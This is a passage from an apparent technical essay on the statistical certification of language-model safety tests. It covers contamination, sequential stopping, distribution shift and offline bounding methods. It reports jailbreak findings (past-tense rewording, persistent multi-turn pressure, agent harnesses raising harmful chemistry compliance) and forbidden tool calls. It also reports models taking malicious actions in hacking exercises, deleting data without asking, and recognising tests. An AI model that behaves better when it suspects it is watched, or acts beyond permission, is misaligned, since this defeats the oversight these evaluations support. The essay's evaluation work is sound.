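Searching the training data for exact copies of test questions isn't enough. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on paraphrased test questions. It matched GPT-4's scores on some widely used benchmarks, and the usual search for matching strings of text did not catch the paraphrases.

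Contamination doesn't affect all models equally. Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, a public mathematics benchmark, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, while many leading models scored about the same. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions tended to drop more.

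These studies cover capability tests. Contamination is harder to detect in safety tests. A model that has memorised a mathematics problem may recite its answer, but a refusal looks the same whether or not the model has seen the prompt. Developers also rarely publish their safety training data.

Related evidence suggests that refusals can depend on familiar wording. For *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion rewrote harmful requests from JailbreakBench in the past tense. GPT-4o complied with 1 percent of the direct requests, but for 88 percent of them it complied with at least one of 20 past-tense versions. This shows that a model can refuse nearly every request in one phrasing and still fail often in another. However, 20 tries give a model many more chances to fail than one, and the result doesn't prove that JailbreakBench was in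 GPT-4o's training data.

Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful prompts. This is a normal part of safety training and may well help with other requests, but the developer has to measure that improvement on prompts the model hasn't seen.

### Hidden and refreshed tests

Keeping prompts secret, as MLCommons does with AILuminate's official test, prevents direct training on them if the secrecy holds. Secrecy is difficult to maintain when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the prompts have to pass through those servers. The tester then needs either an agreement that the developer won't keep or study the prompts, or a copy of the model to run elsewhere.

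Keeping a test's prompts secret also doesn't stop developers from tuning against its scores if the organisation runs the test many times and returns exact failure counts for each category.

Publishing practice prompts from the same source as the hidden ones need not invalidate the certificate. If the hidden prompts are new draws from the same population, and a developer trains on the practice set until the model's failure rate over that population is low, the certificate is correct. But it covers only that population, and training may have improved the model's behaviour there far more than elsewhere.

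Using fresh prompts for every attempt is a stronger remedy, because earlier results then reveal nothing specific about the next test, but developers still need to count attempts. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, study systems that generate an answer, score it and revise it until the score is good enough. They prove that if a task is beyond the system's abilities and each round has at least a 5 percent chance of a misleadingly good score, regardless of earlier rounds, the chance of a false release within 20 rounds is at least 63 percent. The risk accumulates in the same way when a developer keeps retraining a bad checkpoint and testing it on new prompts.

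Fresh prompts and a Bonferroni correction can deal with both problems. A hidden pool of 12,000 prompts, about the size of AILuminate's official test, could supply 20 attempts with 597 unused prompts each. After a failed attempt, the tester could give that batch to the engineers, who would learn far more from the prompts than from a score. This method works only if the batches are unrelated, so prompts from the same template should go into the same batch.

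The main drawback is having to write new prompts. Outsiders also can't inspect a hidden test for badly written prompts or grading errors, as they can with a public one. Releasing each batch after its last use would let them check the old prompts while the next ones stay secret.

### Stopping when the results look good

A developer can make the same mistake with a single checkpoint by checking the result after every response and stopping as soon as the upper bound falls below the limit. The Clopper–Pearson bound has an error level of δ at one sample size chosen in advance. Each extra check gives a bad checkpoint another chance to pass because of a temporary run of good responses.

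Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, measured this effect for model rankings. They simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times along the way. Standard methods with a nominal error level of 5 percent produced at least one false statement in 30 to 51 percent of runs, depending on the test. The repeated checking caused the problem, since the same methods produced false statements in less than 4 percent of runs with a single planned check.

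Lanotte's simulation is closer to certification because it compares one candidate at a time with a required success rate. Each of the 1,000 runs provided up to 6,000 outcomes. The table shows the number of runs in which each procedure accepted the candidate, and the median number of outcomes it needed when the candidate was good.

| True success rate | Ordinary exact test, repeated | Exact test with error spending | Hoeffding bound with error spending |
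|---|---|---|---|
| 89.0% (too low) | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| 89.9% (too low) | 190 | 0 | 0 |
| 98.0% (good enough) | 1,000 (median 54) | 1,000 (median 240) | 1,000 (median 1,461) |

Error spending divides δ among all possible looks so that the shares never add up to more than δ. In Lanotte's schedule, the first look gets 61 percent of δ, the second 15 percent and the tenth 0.6 percent. The last two columns differ so much because Hoeffding's inequality is loose when failures are rare. Lanotte needs this inequality because it remains valid when the chance of success changes with earlier outcomes. The exact test assumes independent outcomes with a constant success rate, which is also the usual assumption for stored prompts.

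A bound is anytime-valid if its error level holds over all sample sizes at once, so the developer can check the result after every response and stop at any point. The betting method that Kotte tested on graded scores has this property, because a bad checkpoint has at most a 5 percent chance of bringing the gambler's wealth to 20, however long the test runs.

With a limit of 1 percent and a bet size of 0.5, a checkpoint with no failures reaches 20 after 601 responses, and each failure adds about 138 responses. The developer in the running example, who falls short after 520 clean responses, could continue testing. The table compares this with a planned test that would pass a checkpoint with the given failure rate at least 95 percent of the time.

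| True failure rate | Planned test | Betting, average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 601 |
| 0.2% | 913 | about 830 |
| 0.5% | about 3,100 | about 1,940 |

With betting, a perfect checkpoint needs twice as many prompts, but one that fails at half the limit needs over a third fewer on average. Individual runs can be much longer than the average. With this bet size, a checkpoint that fails on more than about 0.72 percent of prompts tends to lose wealth and may never pass, even though it meets the limit. Smaller bets would help such checkpoints but slow down the better ones.

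Khosravi and Huo report larger savings for rankings. Using stored results for 395 language models, they determined whether each model was among the top three on the knowledge test MMLU with 6.2 percent of the full evaluation. Most of the models were far from third place, so their evaluations could stop early. For the twenty highest-scoring models alone, they needed 31 percent. With a single check of the results planned for the halfway point, their method separated about as many pairs of models as the best ordinary method on most benchmarks, but the ordinary methods did better at an early planned check.

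The method requires the evaluator to put the questions in random order before the run. Stopping a safety test early also requires random order, because if the prompts are grouped by topic, the developer might stop before reaching the topics on which the checkpoint fails.

### How many of the issued certificates are false?

Most of the certificates a procedure issues can be false even if it accounts for every attempt and every look. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, found an example in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from recorded behaviour instead of by trial and error. They select recordings to train on and certify that at most a given share of the selection is unsafe. The certificate relies on a fixed sequence of thresholds and a random sample of safety-labelled recordings (200 in their main experiments).

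To check the guarantee, the researchers repeated the sampling 2,000 times for each combination of task, random seed and sample size. With δ at 10 percent, the probability of issuing a false certificate never exceeded 7.8 percent. But on a simulated walking task called Ant, every certificate issued was false, because even the safest available selection was over the limit. The procedure issued certificates in less than 1 percent of the Ant draws, so the error rate across all draws was still below 1 percent.

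The two rates are linked by a simple division. The share of issued certificates that are false equals the probability of issuing a false one divided by the probability of issuing any, so it is at most

δ / P(certificate issued)

Haroon and Fleming suggest estimating the denominator from the same labelled sample and reporting it with the certificate, along with the resulting bound.

The same division of δ by the pass rate applies to a developer's record over many checkpoints. If only 6 percent of checkpoints pass a test at δ = 5 percent, up to 5/6, or 83 percent, of the certificates could be false in the long run. Outsiders can make this calculation only if the developer also reports the checkpoints that didn't pass.

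## Does the bound still hold after release?

A certificate describes the population that the test prompts came from, but a released checkpoint also meets requests from outside it. Unless something links the two, a low failure rate in the test is compatible with any failure rate in use. An invented checkpoint is enough to show this:

- It refuses every harmful request made in one message and complies with every harmful request spread over several messages.
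- Its failure rate is 0 percent on a test of single messages and 100 percent among people who spread their harmful requests out.

Kaur gives a general version, in which a checkpoint fails only on requests from a set that is vanishingly rare in the test but makes up nearly all requests after release.

### Assumptions that link the test to use

Suppose no kind of request is more than w times as common in use as in the test population. Let Q(x) be the share of kind x in the test population, P(x) its share in use, and θ(x) the checkpoint's failure rate on it. Then

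failure rate in use = Σ P(x) θ(x) ≤ Σ w Q(x) θ(x) = w × p

so the developer can multiply the upper bound on p by w. If requests in French make up 2 percent of the test population and 20 percent of use, w is at least 10. With w = 10, the bound in the running example rises from 0.57 to 5.7 percent. The failure rate would only get that high if all the failures were in kinds of request that had become ten times as common, but a clean run can't rule that out.

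At a risk limit of 1 percent, the 520 clean prompts allow a w of up to about 1.7. A w of 10 would require 2,995 clean prompts, because the bound on the test population would have to be 0.1 percent.

The calculation also assumes that, for each kind of request, the checkpoint fails as often in use as in the test. A category like "requests about weapons" is too broad for this to hold if the test requests are blunt and users disguise what they want.

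Some requests in use may have no counterpart in the test, and in that case no finite w exists. The developer can instead add the total variation distance to the bound. This distance is the largest difference in any set of requests' probability between the two populations. If 5 percent of requests in use are new and the rest keep the test's proportions, the distance is 5 percent and the bound becomes 5.6 percent, which allows for the checkpoint failing on every new request. With a limit of 1 percent, the distance in the running example can be at most 0.43 percentage points, or about one request in 235.

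Adding the distance makes the bound looser than necessary when the only change is that familiar requests become more common. In the French example, the distance is at least 18 points, so the bound would be at least 18.6 percent instead of 5.7 percent. A developer can combine the two methods by multiplying the bound by w for familiar kinds of request and adding the share of requests that are of new kinds. With w = 1.5 and one request in a thousand of a new kind, the combined bound is 0.96 percent.

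For ordinary requests, a developer can estimate w and the distance by sorting a sample of an earlier model's traffic into kinds and comparing each kind's share of the sample with its share of the test.

Traffic logs help much less with attacks that nobody has invented yet. Such an attack makes up none of the test or the logs, and its later share of traffic depends on how well it works, because people repeat and pass on attacks that succeed. Before researchers published the past-tense attack on GPT-4o, a developer had little reason to count past-tense requests. A developer can assume a ceiling on the share of new attacks and watch for signs that it is too low, but past traffic can't establish that ceiling.

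### Benchmark prompts and user queries

Kaur used two methods to compare prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The first compared the words in the prompts, giving more weight to rare ones. The second used a small language model that represents texts with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second, but their similarity to the user queries was only 0.057 and 0.055.

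This is good evidence that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, though nobody designed them to. But average similarity can't be converted into w or into a total variation distance, and users ask about so many things that their queries would have a low similarity to almost any narrow collection. By two further measures, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as they are from the user queries. That fits poorly with Kaur's description of them as partly redundant, and it suggests that a model that passes one may not pass the other.

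Kaur acknowledges that the comparison also doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. The queries sample ordinary use, and a benchmark could be far from that but close to what attackers send, as its makers intend. To find out, researchers would need a large collection of real attack traffic. Kaur knows of no public one and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

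A developer can avoid much of the problem by drawing test cases from its own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this kind on 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, OpenAI had Astra write a new final turn to replace the original, while another model simulated tool replies. A monitoring model flagged 34 of the new turns, or 0.063 percent, for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking.

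If the tasks were independent, the upper bound on the rate of such flags would be about 0.08 percent. For tasks like these, w should be close to 1 as long as staff keep making similar requests. Extending the claim to customers would require a further argument. OpenAI warns that the results do not directly measure external safety because internal and external use differ.

### Aren't red-team prompts harder than real requests?

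A developer might reply that a checkpoint that passes red-team prompts should do even better with ordinary users, because people write those prompts to provoke failures.

The bound is often conservative for the average failure rate. Suppose ordinary requests never produce a failure, while attackers send one request in a thousand and succeed half the time. The failure rate in use is then 0.05 percent, well below the 0.57 percent bound. If attackers sent 2 percent of requests, the rate would be 1 percent and the bound would be too low. In both cases half of the attacks succeed, and someone worried about attackers probably wants to know that success rate.

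The kind of difficulty also matters. AdvBench's blunt wording makes the harm easy to recognise, so a disguised request about a milder subject may be harder for the checkpoint to handle. Prompts that are hard for one model may also be easy for the next. OpenAI's stored jailbreaks came from attacker models instructed to get past earlier GPT models, so those models do badly on them by design, while Astra refuses most of them. To test whether the improvement extends beyond familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data.

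A bound from an adversarial test is conservative for a stated population of prompts if the checkpoint fails at least as often on the test as on that population. A developer can look for evidence of this by running both adversarial and ordinary prompts on earlier checkpoints that fail often enough to compare. If the adversarial prompts gave the higher failure rate every time, the developer could reasonably assume the same of the new checkpoint in ordinary use, but would not have shown it.

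### When safe and harmful releases leave the same record

More elaborate analysis of the same test results can't replace a linking assumption. In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) prove this for updates to AI agents, using what they call a standard argument.

In one example, a hospital tests a rule that gives on-call clinicians a temporary token for exporting records, and every stored request passes. In one version of the hospital, the system cancels each token before the next shift. In another, a separate program keeps renewing some of the tokens, and a later change sends more records of a rare patient group through the sessions that use them. The test record includes none of these details, so it is the same in both versions, even though the rule is safe in the first and harmful in the second.

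The theorem covers any decision rule that sees only the record, including one that uses random numbers. The rule can deploy the update, hold it back or abstain. If the record has the same distribution in the safe and harmful worlds, the rule must deploy with the same probability in both, and likewise for holding back and abstaining. Deploying is a mistake in the harmful world, and holding back is a mistake in the safe one. If the rule abstains with probability r, the two mistakes have probabilities that add up to 1 − r, so

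the larger error probability ≥ (1 − r) / 2

A rule that never abstains is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. A rule that abstains 20 percent of the time is wrong at least 40 percent of the time in one of them.

Certificates can still be useful, because the theorem applies only while both worlds remain possible, and a linking assumption excludes some worlds. If a developer has good reason to think that w is at most 10, the 520 clean prompts are evidence against every world in which the failure rate in use is above 5.7 percent.

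Behera and Payal also built 272 pairs of simulated updates, with one safe and one harmful version in each pair. The updates changed access rules, schedules or how a server was shared. Each pair ran for 50 rounds, and all 13,600 records were byte-for-byte identical between the two versions. Nine offline decision rules made the same choices for both versions every time.

This result was almost guaranteed, because the program that generated the pairs rejected any pair whose records differed. The experiment confirms that the correct answers didn't leak into the records. It doesn't estimate how often real tests produce identical records for such pairs, and Behera and Payal don't claim that it does.

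They then gave a monitor harm outcomes collected after the update and labelled by the group affected. The monitor approves an update once the upper bound on harm is at most 15 percent for every group, and stops it once any group's lower bound is above 15 percent. Until either happens, it reports that it cannot decide. Its bounds use Hoeffding's inequality with error spending.

The table shows how often the decision was correct. The harder set contains 18 settings with small margins, rare groups or missing outcomes.

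| Outcomes sought | Safe approved, 272 pairs | Harmful stopped, 272 pairs | Safe approved, harder set | Harmful stopped, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 2,500 | 63% | 63% | 5% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| 20,000 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% |

For the 272 pairs, an update counts as correctly decided if the monitor was right in at least 16 of 20 simulated runs. The rate of approving harmful updates rounds to zero throughout, but the monitor's caution left many runs undecided, including about 70 percent of those in the harder set after 20,000 outcomes. A tighter bound met the researchers' standard for reliable decisions in 9 of the 18 settings, compared with 4 for the Hoeffding bound.

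Fresh outcomes can therefore restore the missing distinction, but a developer gets them only by releasing the system to somebody. The monitor also relies on the assumptions that outcomes are independent, that each group's harm rate stays constant, and that missing outcomes are unrelated to harm.

### Same weights, different system

The checkpoint's failure rate on each kind of request, θ(x), stays the same when the mix of requests changes, but it can change when the system around the model does. If it changes, the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold, even when w is 1.

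Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent the same 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both directly and through five scientific agent harnesses. A harness is the software and instructions that connect a model to tools and manage its steps. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least one of three responses to the request was harmful.

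Without a harness, GPT-5.2 failed on one of 50 requests. If the requests were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 9.1 percent. With the same weights and requests, it failed on 2 percent inside the STELLA harness, 20 percent inside ChemToolAgent, 24 percent inside Biomni and 72 percent inside DrugAgent. The researchers don't know which parts of the harnesses caused the increases. They used GPT-5.5 to judge the responses and didn't have chemists check the answers, but only a very poor judge would produce a gap between 2 and 72 percent.

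None of the harnesses raised the failure rate of GPT-6 Luna, the newest model, on direct requests. But when an attacker reworded requests in response to the model's answers, the model failed 2 percent of the time without a harness and 8 to 30 percent of the time with one. A developer who tested only direct requests would have missed this increase. One harness, CACTUS, lowered GPT-5.2's failure rate under the same attack by 20 percentage points.

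Access to tools can matter even without an elaborate harness. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues gave five open-weight models matched versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was ordinary chat, and another came with tools, such as one for wiring money. Depending on the model, 10 to 52 percent of the requests refused in chat led to a forbidden tool call in the matching tool version. The model with the lowest figure, Command R 7B, called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because the tool versions named specific tools and the chat versions didn't.

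*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that refusals of harmful requests weaken when models that handle both images and text use tools. One suggested cause is that the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results pile up. Repeating the original request and image just before the final response partly restored the refusals.

The system prompt is easier to change than the tools, and its effect is hard to predict. Gupta and colleagues found that safety reminders in the system prompt cut the share of refused requests that led to forbidden calls from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25 to 23 percent for Mistral 7B. A system prompt that encouraged tool use raised Mistral's figure to 49 percent.

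Newer models can be sensitive to their instructions too. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, telling GPT-5.6 Sol when to ask for the user's approval reduced the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent. With the same instructions, Astra's rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. If a checkpoint is certified with such instructions, the certificate no longer applies once a customer deletes them.

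Launching in a new language changes the requests, not the system. If every test prompt was in English, Hindi's share of the test was zero, so no finite w covers a launch in Hindi. The developer could translate the 520 prompts into Hindi and run them again to get a separate bound for those requests. The translated prompts would still lack Hindi idioms, local laws and local ways of asking for harmful things.

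### From one message to a long conversation

The bound in the running example applies to the first response in a conversation. Even if every later response had the same 0.57 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, a conversation with 50 responses would have a 25 percent chance of containing at least one failure. In practice, later responses can be much worse than the first.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models with two harmful requests, one for medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for an answer. At first, 85 to 100 percent of responses were safe, depending on the model and request. By the sixth response the range was 38 to 61 percent, and by the 51st it was 15 to 44 percent.

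The simulated user's messages became safer over time while the model's responses got worse, so more aggressive requests don't seem to explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions remain in the conversation and encourage further ones. They caution that the program that graded the messages may have missed harmful aims expressed in harmless words.

The study generated 2,500 long conversations for each model and request, but it used only two starting requests, which is too few to estimate how common such declines are across requests. It also relied on a single grading program. It does show that a good first response is a poor guide to what happens when a user persists.

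Other studies found similar gaps in other settings. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that frontier models which look robust in static tests can fail quickly and reproducibly in structured conversations. In *SafeMT* (2025), a test of models that handle images and text, harmful responses generally increased with the number of turns. But the same query could draw a harmful response in rounds 2 and 8 and not in rounds 4 and 6, so a model that passes at one length may still fail at a shorter one.

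Single-prompt tests still give some information about how models behave in conversations. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.73 between models' average scores on single requests and on conversations. But some models ranked very differently on the two: DeepSeek-V2-Lite was third on single requests and eighth in conversations, while GLM-4-32B was sixth on single requests and first in conversations. The correlation may help a developer choose which checkpoint to examine further, but it can't turn a bound for single prompts into one for conversations. A bound for conversations requires testing whole conversations, each counted as one trial, or using one of the more demanding methods that certify a specified set of conversations.

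### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

If a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, its failure rate after release can exceed the bound even when the stored prompts are a perfect sample of real requests.

How often models recognise tests depends heavily on the test. In OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting an evaluation in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum, while GPT-5.5's rate at the high setting was 27.7 percent. Models seem to suspect tests built from real work less often than invented scenarios, which is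 another reason to draw prompts from traffic where possible.

These figures count only suspicions that appear in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic calls the rates for Claude Mythos 5 significant and notes that the model doesn't always put its awareness into words. For the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, researchers also looked at the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that they found signs the model suspected it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

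Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic thought the effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour were modest. In the Codex replay, Astra had 53 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol across all tasks, and about 57 percent fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had voiced suspicion. Astra's voiced suspicions therefore don't explain its better result there. But Apollo concluded from its own tests that, given so much suspicion and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. OpenAI suggests treating tests on which a model reasons about its grading much like tests whose prompts were in the training data.

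## What do costlier offline methods add?

The 520 clean responses in the running example don't cover long conversations or attackers who change tactics. One response per prompt also reveals little about what the checkpoint would do on the thousandth try. Researchers have built offline methods for testing all three. Some give bounds with a stated error level, and others give estimates that may be accurate but have no guarantee.

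### Drawing whole conversations at random

To bound how often a model fails in conversations, a developer needs a population of conversations to sample from. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) constructs one with a method called C3LLM. The researchers took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 about chemical and biological harm and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote related but less harmful questions, and the researchers kept 100 of them. For a goal about explosives, one question might be "What did Alfred Nobel contribute to history?" The researchers then linked questions with similar meanings into a graph, leaving out near-duplicates.

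A program draws conversations from the graph by a fixed random rule. One rule picks questions at random and puts a jailbreak in front of a question 20 percent of the time. Another follows the links, so each question relates to the one before. A version of this rule always ends close to the harmful goal. An adaptive rule tends to move towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal. GPT-4o judges the replies, and a conversation counts as a failure if any reply achieves the goal.

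Even under the adaptive rule, each conversation is an independent trial because it starts afresh and follows the same rule as the others, so the Clopper–Pearson method applies. The sampling assumption is also safer here than with AdvBench, because the program actually draws at random from a population that is written down. A goal's 100 questions can form about nine billion sequences of five, and the bound covers every sequence the rule can produce, weighted by its probability.

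Wang and colleagues drew 50 conversations for each combination of goal and rule. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds of their two-sided 95 percent intervals for the cybercrime goals.

| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Linked questions ending near the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0.1–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 31–60% |
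| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 43–72% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 53–81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 54–81% |

Which kind of conversation is more dangerous depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse when linked questions led up to the goal, while DeepSeek-R1 did worse with random questions and jailbreaks. A developer who tested only one kind could easily pick the one its model handles well.

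For gpt-oss-120b, the lower end of the interval was more than 5 percentage points above the failure rate on single questions in 110 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and rule. Part of that gap arises because a conversation gives the model several chances to fail. When the researchers compared the intervals with a fixed set of five-question conversations instead, only 2 combinations showed such a gap. Testing conversations rather than single questions therefore revealed most of the extra risk, and a fixed set of conversations would have found much of it.

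Fifty conversations can be enough to show that a model is bad, but they are too few to certify a good one at a low limit. With no failures in 50, the one-sided upper bound on the failure rate at δ = 5 percent is 5.8 percent. Certifying a limit of 1 percent requires 299 conversations without a failure for each goal and rule, or 20,332 for all 68 goals under one rule. If the developer only needs to bound the average failure rate over the goals, it can draw a goal at random for each conversation, and 299 conversations without a failure are enough.

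The method works on any model that returns text. However, its bound covers only conversations drawn from this graph, so it may not hold for real attackers, who write their own questions.

### Searching for the attacker's best settings

An attacker won't choose a method at random if one works better than the others. *PROSAC* (2024) bounds the highest failure rate over all the listed settings of a given attack. Liu, Zhi and colleagues developed the method for image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with small changes to a picture. The settings include how far the attack changes the picture at each step. A failure is a picture that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

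A developer uses Learn then Test to find at least one safe setting of its own safeguards, but here the model must be safe at every setting the attacker could choose. It passes only if the largest p-value across those settings is at most δ. Each test can therefore use the full δ, as when a checkpoint must pass in every harm category.

Attacking the whole test set at every setting would be slow, so Liu and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the p-values found so far, then tries the setting that could plausibly have the highest p-value. The search may still miss the worst setting, but they show that a slightly stricter test accounts for this.

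In the 2024 experiments, only one of the three attacks had settings to search, and it had two, so the results are weak evidence of how well the search handles many settings. In the later version, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used other attacks and reported that vision transformers are generally harder to fool than an older design called ResNet, and that large models are generally harder to fool than small ones.

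A developer could apply the same idea to a language model. An attack that adds strings to prompts might have 10 possible string lengths, 6 retry limits and 5 sampling temperatures, or 300 combinations. Running all of them on 520 prompts would take 156,000 attacks, while a search that needed only 30 combinations would take 15,600. The certificate would cover only that attack at those settings, and not other attacks such as rewriting the request in the past tense.

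### Adding up the model's own probabilities

Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. A developer with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely a harmful response is without waiting for one to appear. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for one prompt at a time.

Their program treats the possible responses as a branching tree. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished text and runs the model once to get the probabilities of its continuations. When a text is complete, a checker marks it as acceptable or not. The program keeps running totals of the probability of acceptable, unacceptable and unresolved responses.

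Suppose those totals have reached 80 percent acceptable, 6 percent unacceptable and 14 percent unresolved. The failure probability for this prompt is then at least 6 percent, and at most 20 percent because all of the unresolved text might be unacceptable. The calculation involves no sampling, so the interval has no error level and is certain to contain the probability of failure as the checker defines it.

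Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They combined ordinary requests with system prompts designed to provoke violations, and drew 300 of these combinations at random for each task. They call a prompt risky if the model's probability of violating the rule is above 10 percent, and safe otherwise. A prompt remains unclassified if the interval estimate for this probability includes values on both sides of 10 percent.

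In the secure-code task, the model completes C or C++ code at a point where the original code had a flaw, and the Insecure Code Detector checks the result.

| Model | Risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 |

Because the program drew the prompts at random, the Clopper–Pearson method can turn these counts into a lower bound on the share of risky prompts in the whole set of combinations. With 95 percent confidence, at least 27 percent of the secure-code prompts are risky for each model, and at least 46 percent are risky for Llama-3.3-70B. The set contains only 32 pieces of code, each paired with many system prompts, so the bound doesn't extend to code in general.

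In the privacy task, the model sees five names with their email addresses at one company and then a sixth name. It fails if it produces any of 3,294 addresses from the leaked emails of the energy company Enron. At least 42 percent of these prompts are risky for each model. A model might correctly guess an address from the pattern in the examples, so the figure may overstate how much the models have memorised.

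These figures count open prompts as not risky, so they are lower bounds on the risky share. To pass a model, a developer has to count open prompts as risky. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, that means 246 of 300 prompts, and the upper bound on the risky share is roughly 85 percent.

The unresolved probability is also too large for a strict limit. On a third task, which tests for toxic text, Qwen3-4B had the most safe prompts of the five models, 142 of 300. Its failure probability, averaged over the prompts, was between 9 and 32 percent, and that range was due entirely to text the program hadn't resolved. Even if the program had found nothing toxic, it couldn't have certified an average failure rate below 22 percent.

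Each prompt takes about two minutes. The researchers processed 32 at once and finished a task's 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, using one data-centre GPU, or two GPUs for the largest model. But they capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens, and the number of texts to explore grows quickly with length. The bounds also apply only at temperature 1.

Wadhwa and colleagues report that their method, BEAVER, identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling did. The sampling method they compared it with also avoids any chance of error, which makes it very slow. Ordinary sampling with a small error level would often have been enough. On the toxicity task, Llama-3.3-70B produced toxic text at least 76 percent of the time, averaged over prompts. If four of ten responses to a prompt were toxic, that would show, at an error level of about 1 percent, that the prompt produces toxic text more than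 10 percent of the time. Ten responses take at most 320 runs of the model, while BEAVER used 511 on average.

The method is more distinctive for models that reason before they answer. For two such models, the researchers sampled chains of reasoning and bounded the failure probability of the answer that followed each one. Of the chains whose drafted code passed the checker, 22 percent with one model and 49 percent with the other still led to a risky final answer. Someone who judged safety by reading the reasoning would have missed those cases.

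### Lower bounds on harm for one prompt

Nazeri and colleagues also explore the tree of possible responses, but they search only for harmful ones. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to a prompt and compare the model's internal activations on the two groups. The average difference gives a direction associated with harm. They then expand texts that are fairly probable and close to that direction, and add up the probabilities of the harmful texts they find.

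This sum can never exceed the true failure probability, because each harmful text found is one way the model can fail, and the program counts each one only once. If the direction is a poor guide to harm, the program finds less harmful text and the bound is lower but still valid. The method assumes that a harmful text stays harmful whatever follows, which lets the program stop at the first harmful words.

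If a lower bound on the failure rate is above the risk limit, the true rate is too, so the checkpoint fails. A low bound isn't enough to pass a checkpoint, because it may mean that harm is rare or that the search missed much of it. A search that finds nothing gives a lower bound of zero, which is consistent with any failure rate.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for the ingredients of an explosive. After generating 1,000 tokens, the search gave a lower bound of about 0.00004 percent on the failure probability at temperature 1. Sampling about 69 ordinary responses used the same number of tokens. None were harmful, so the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval was 5.2 percent. Together, the bounds put the failure probability between one in 2.4 million and one in 19.

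For a similar request to Phi-4, the lower bound was about two in a hundred trillion. Nazeri and colleagues take the harmful texts they found as proof that the model can't be certified as safe. That follows only if safe means zero probability of harm, but a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. Under any practical risk limit, a lower bound that small is no reason to fail a checkpoint. The harmful texts may still be useful for further training.

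Each experiment covered several temperatures and took about an hour on one H100, a data-centre GPU. The checker counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three substance names, even if it mentioned the substance in a warning.

### Estimating rare failures

Other methods give up the guarantee and instead estimate how often a rare failure happens. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed that testing a single response per request can miss harmful responses. They sent 313 StrongREJECT requests to five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable response was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 responses per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

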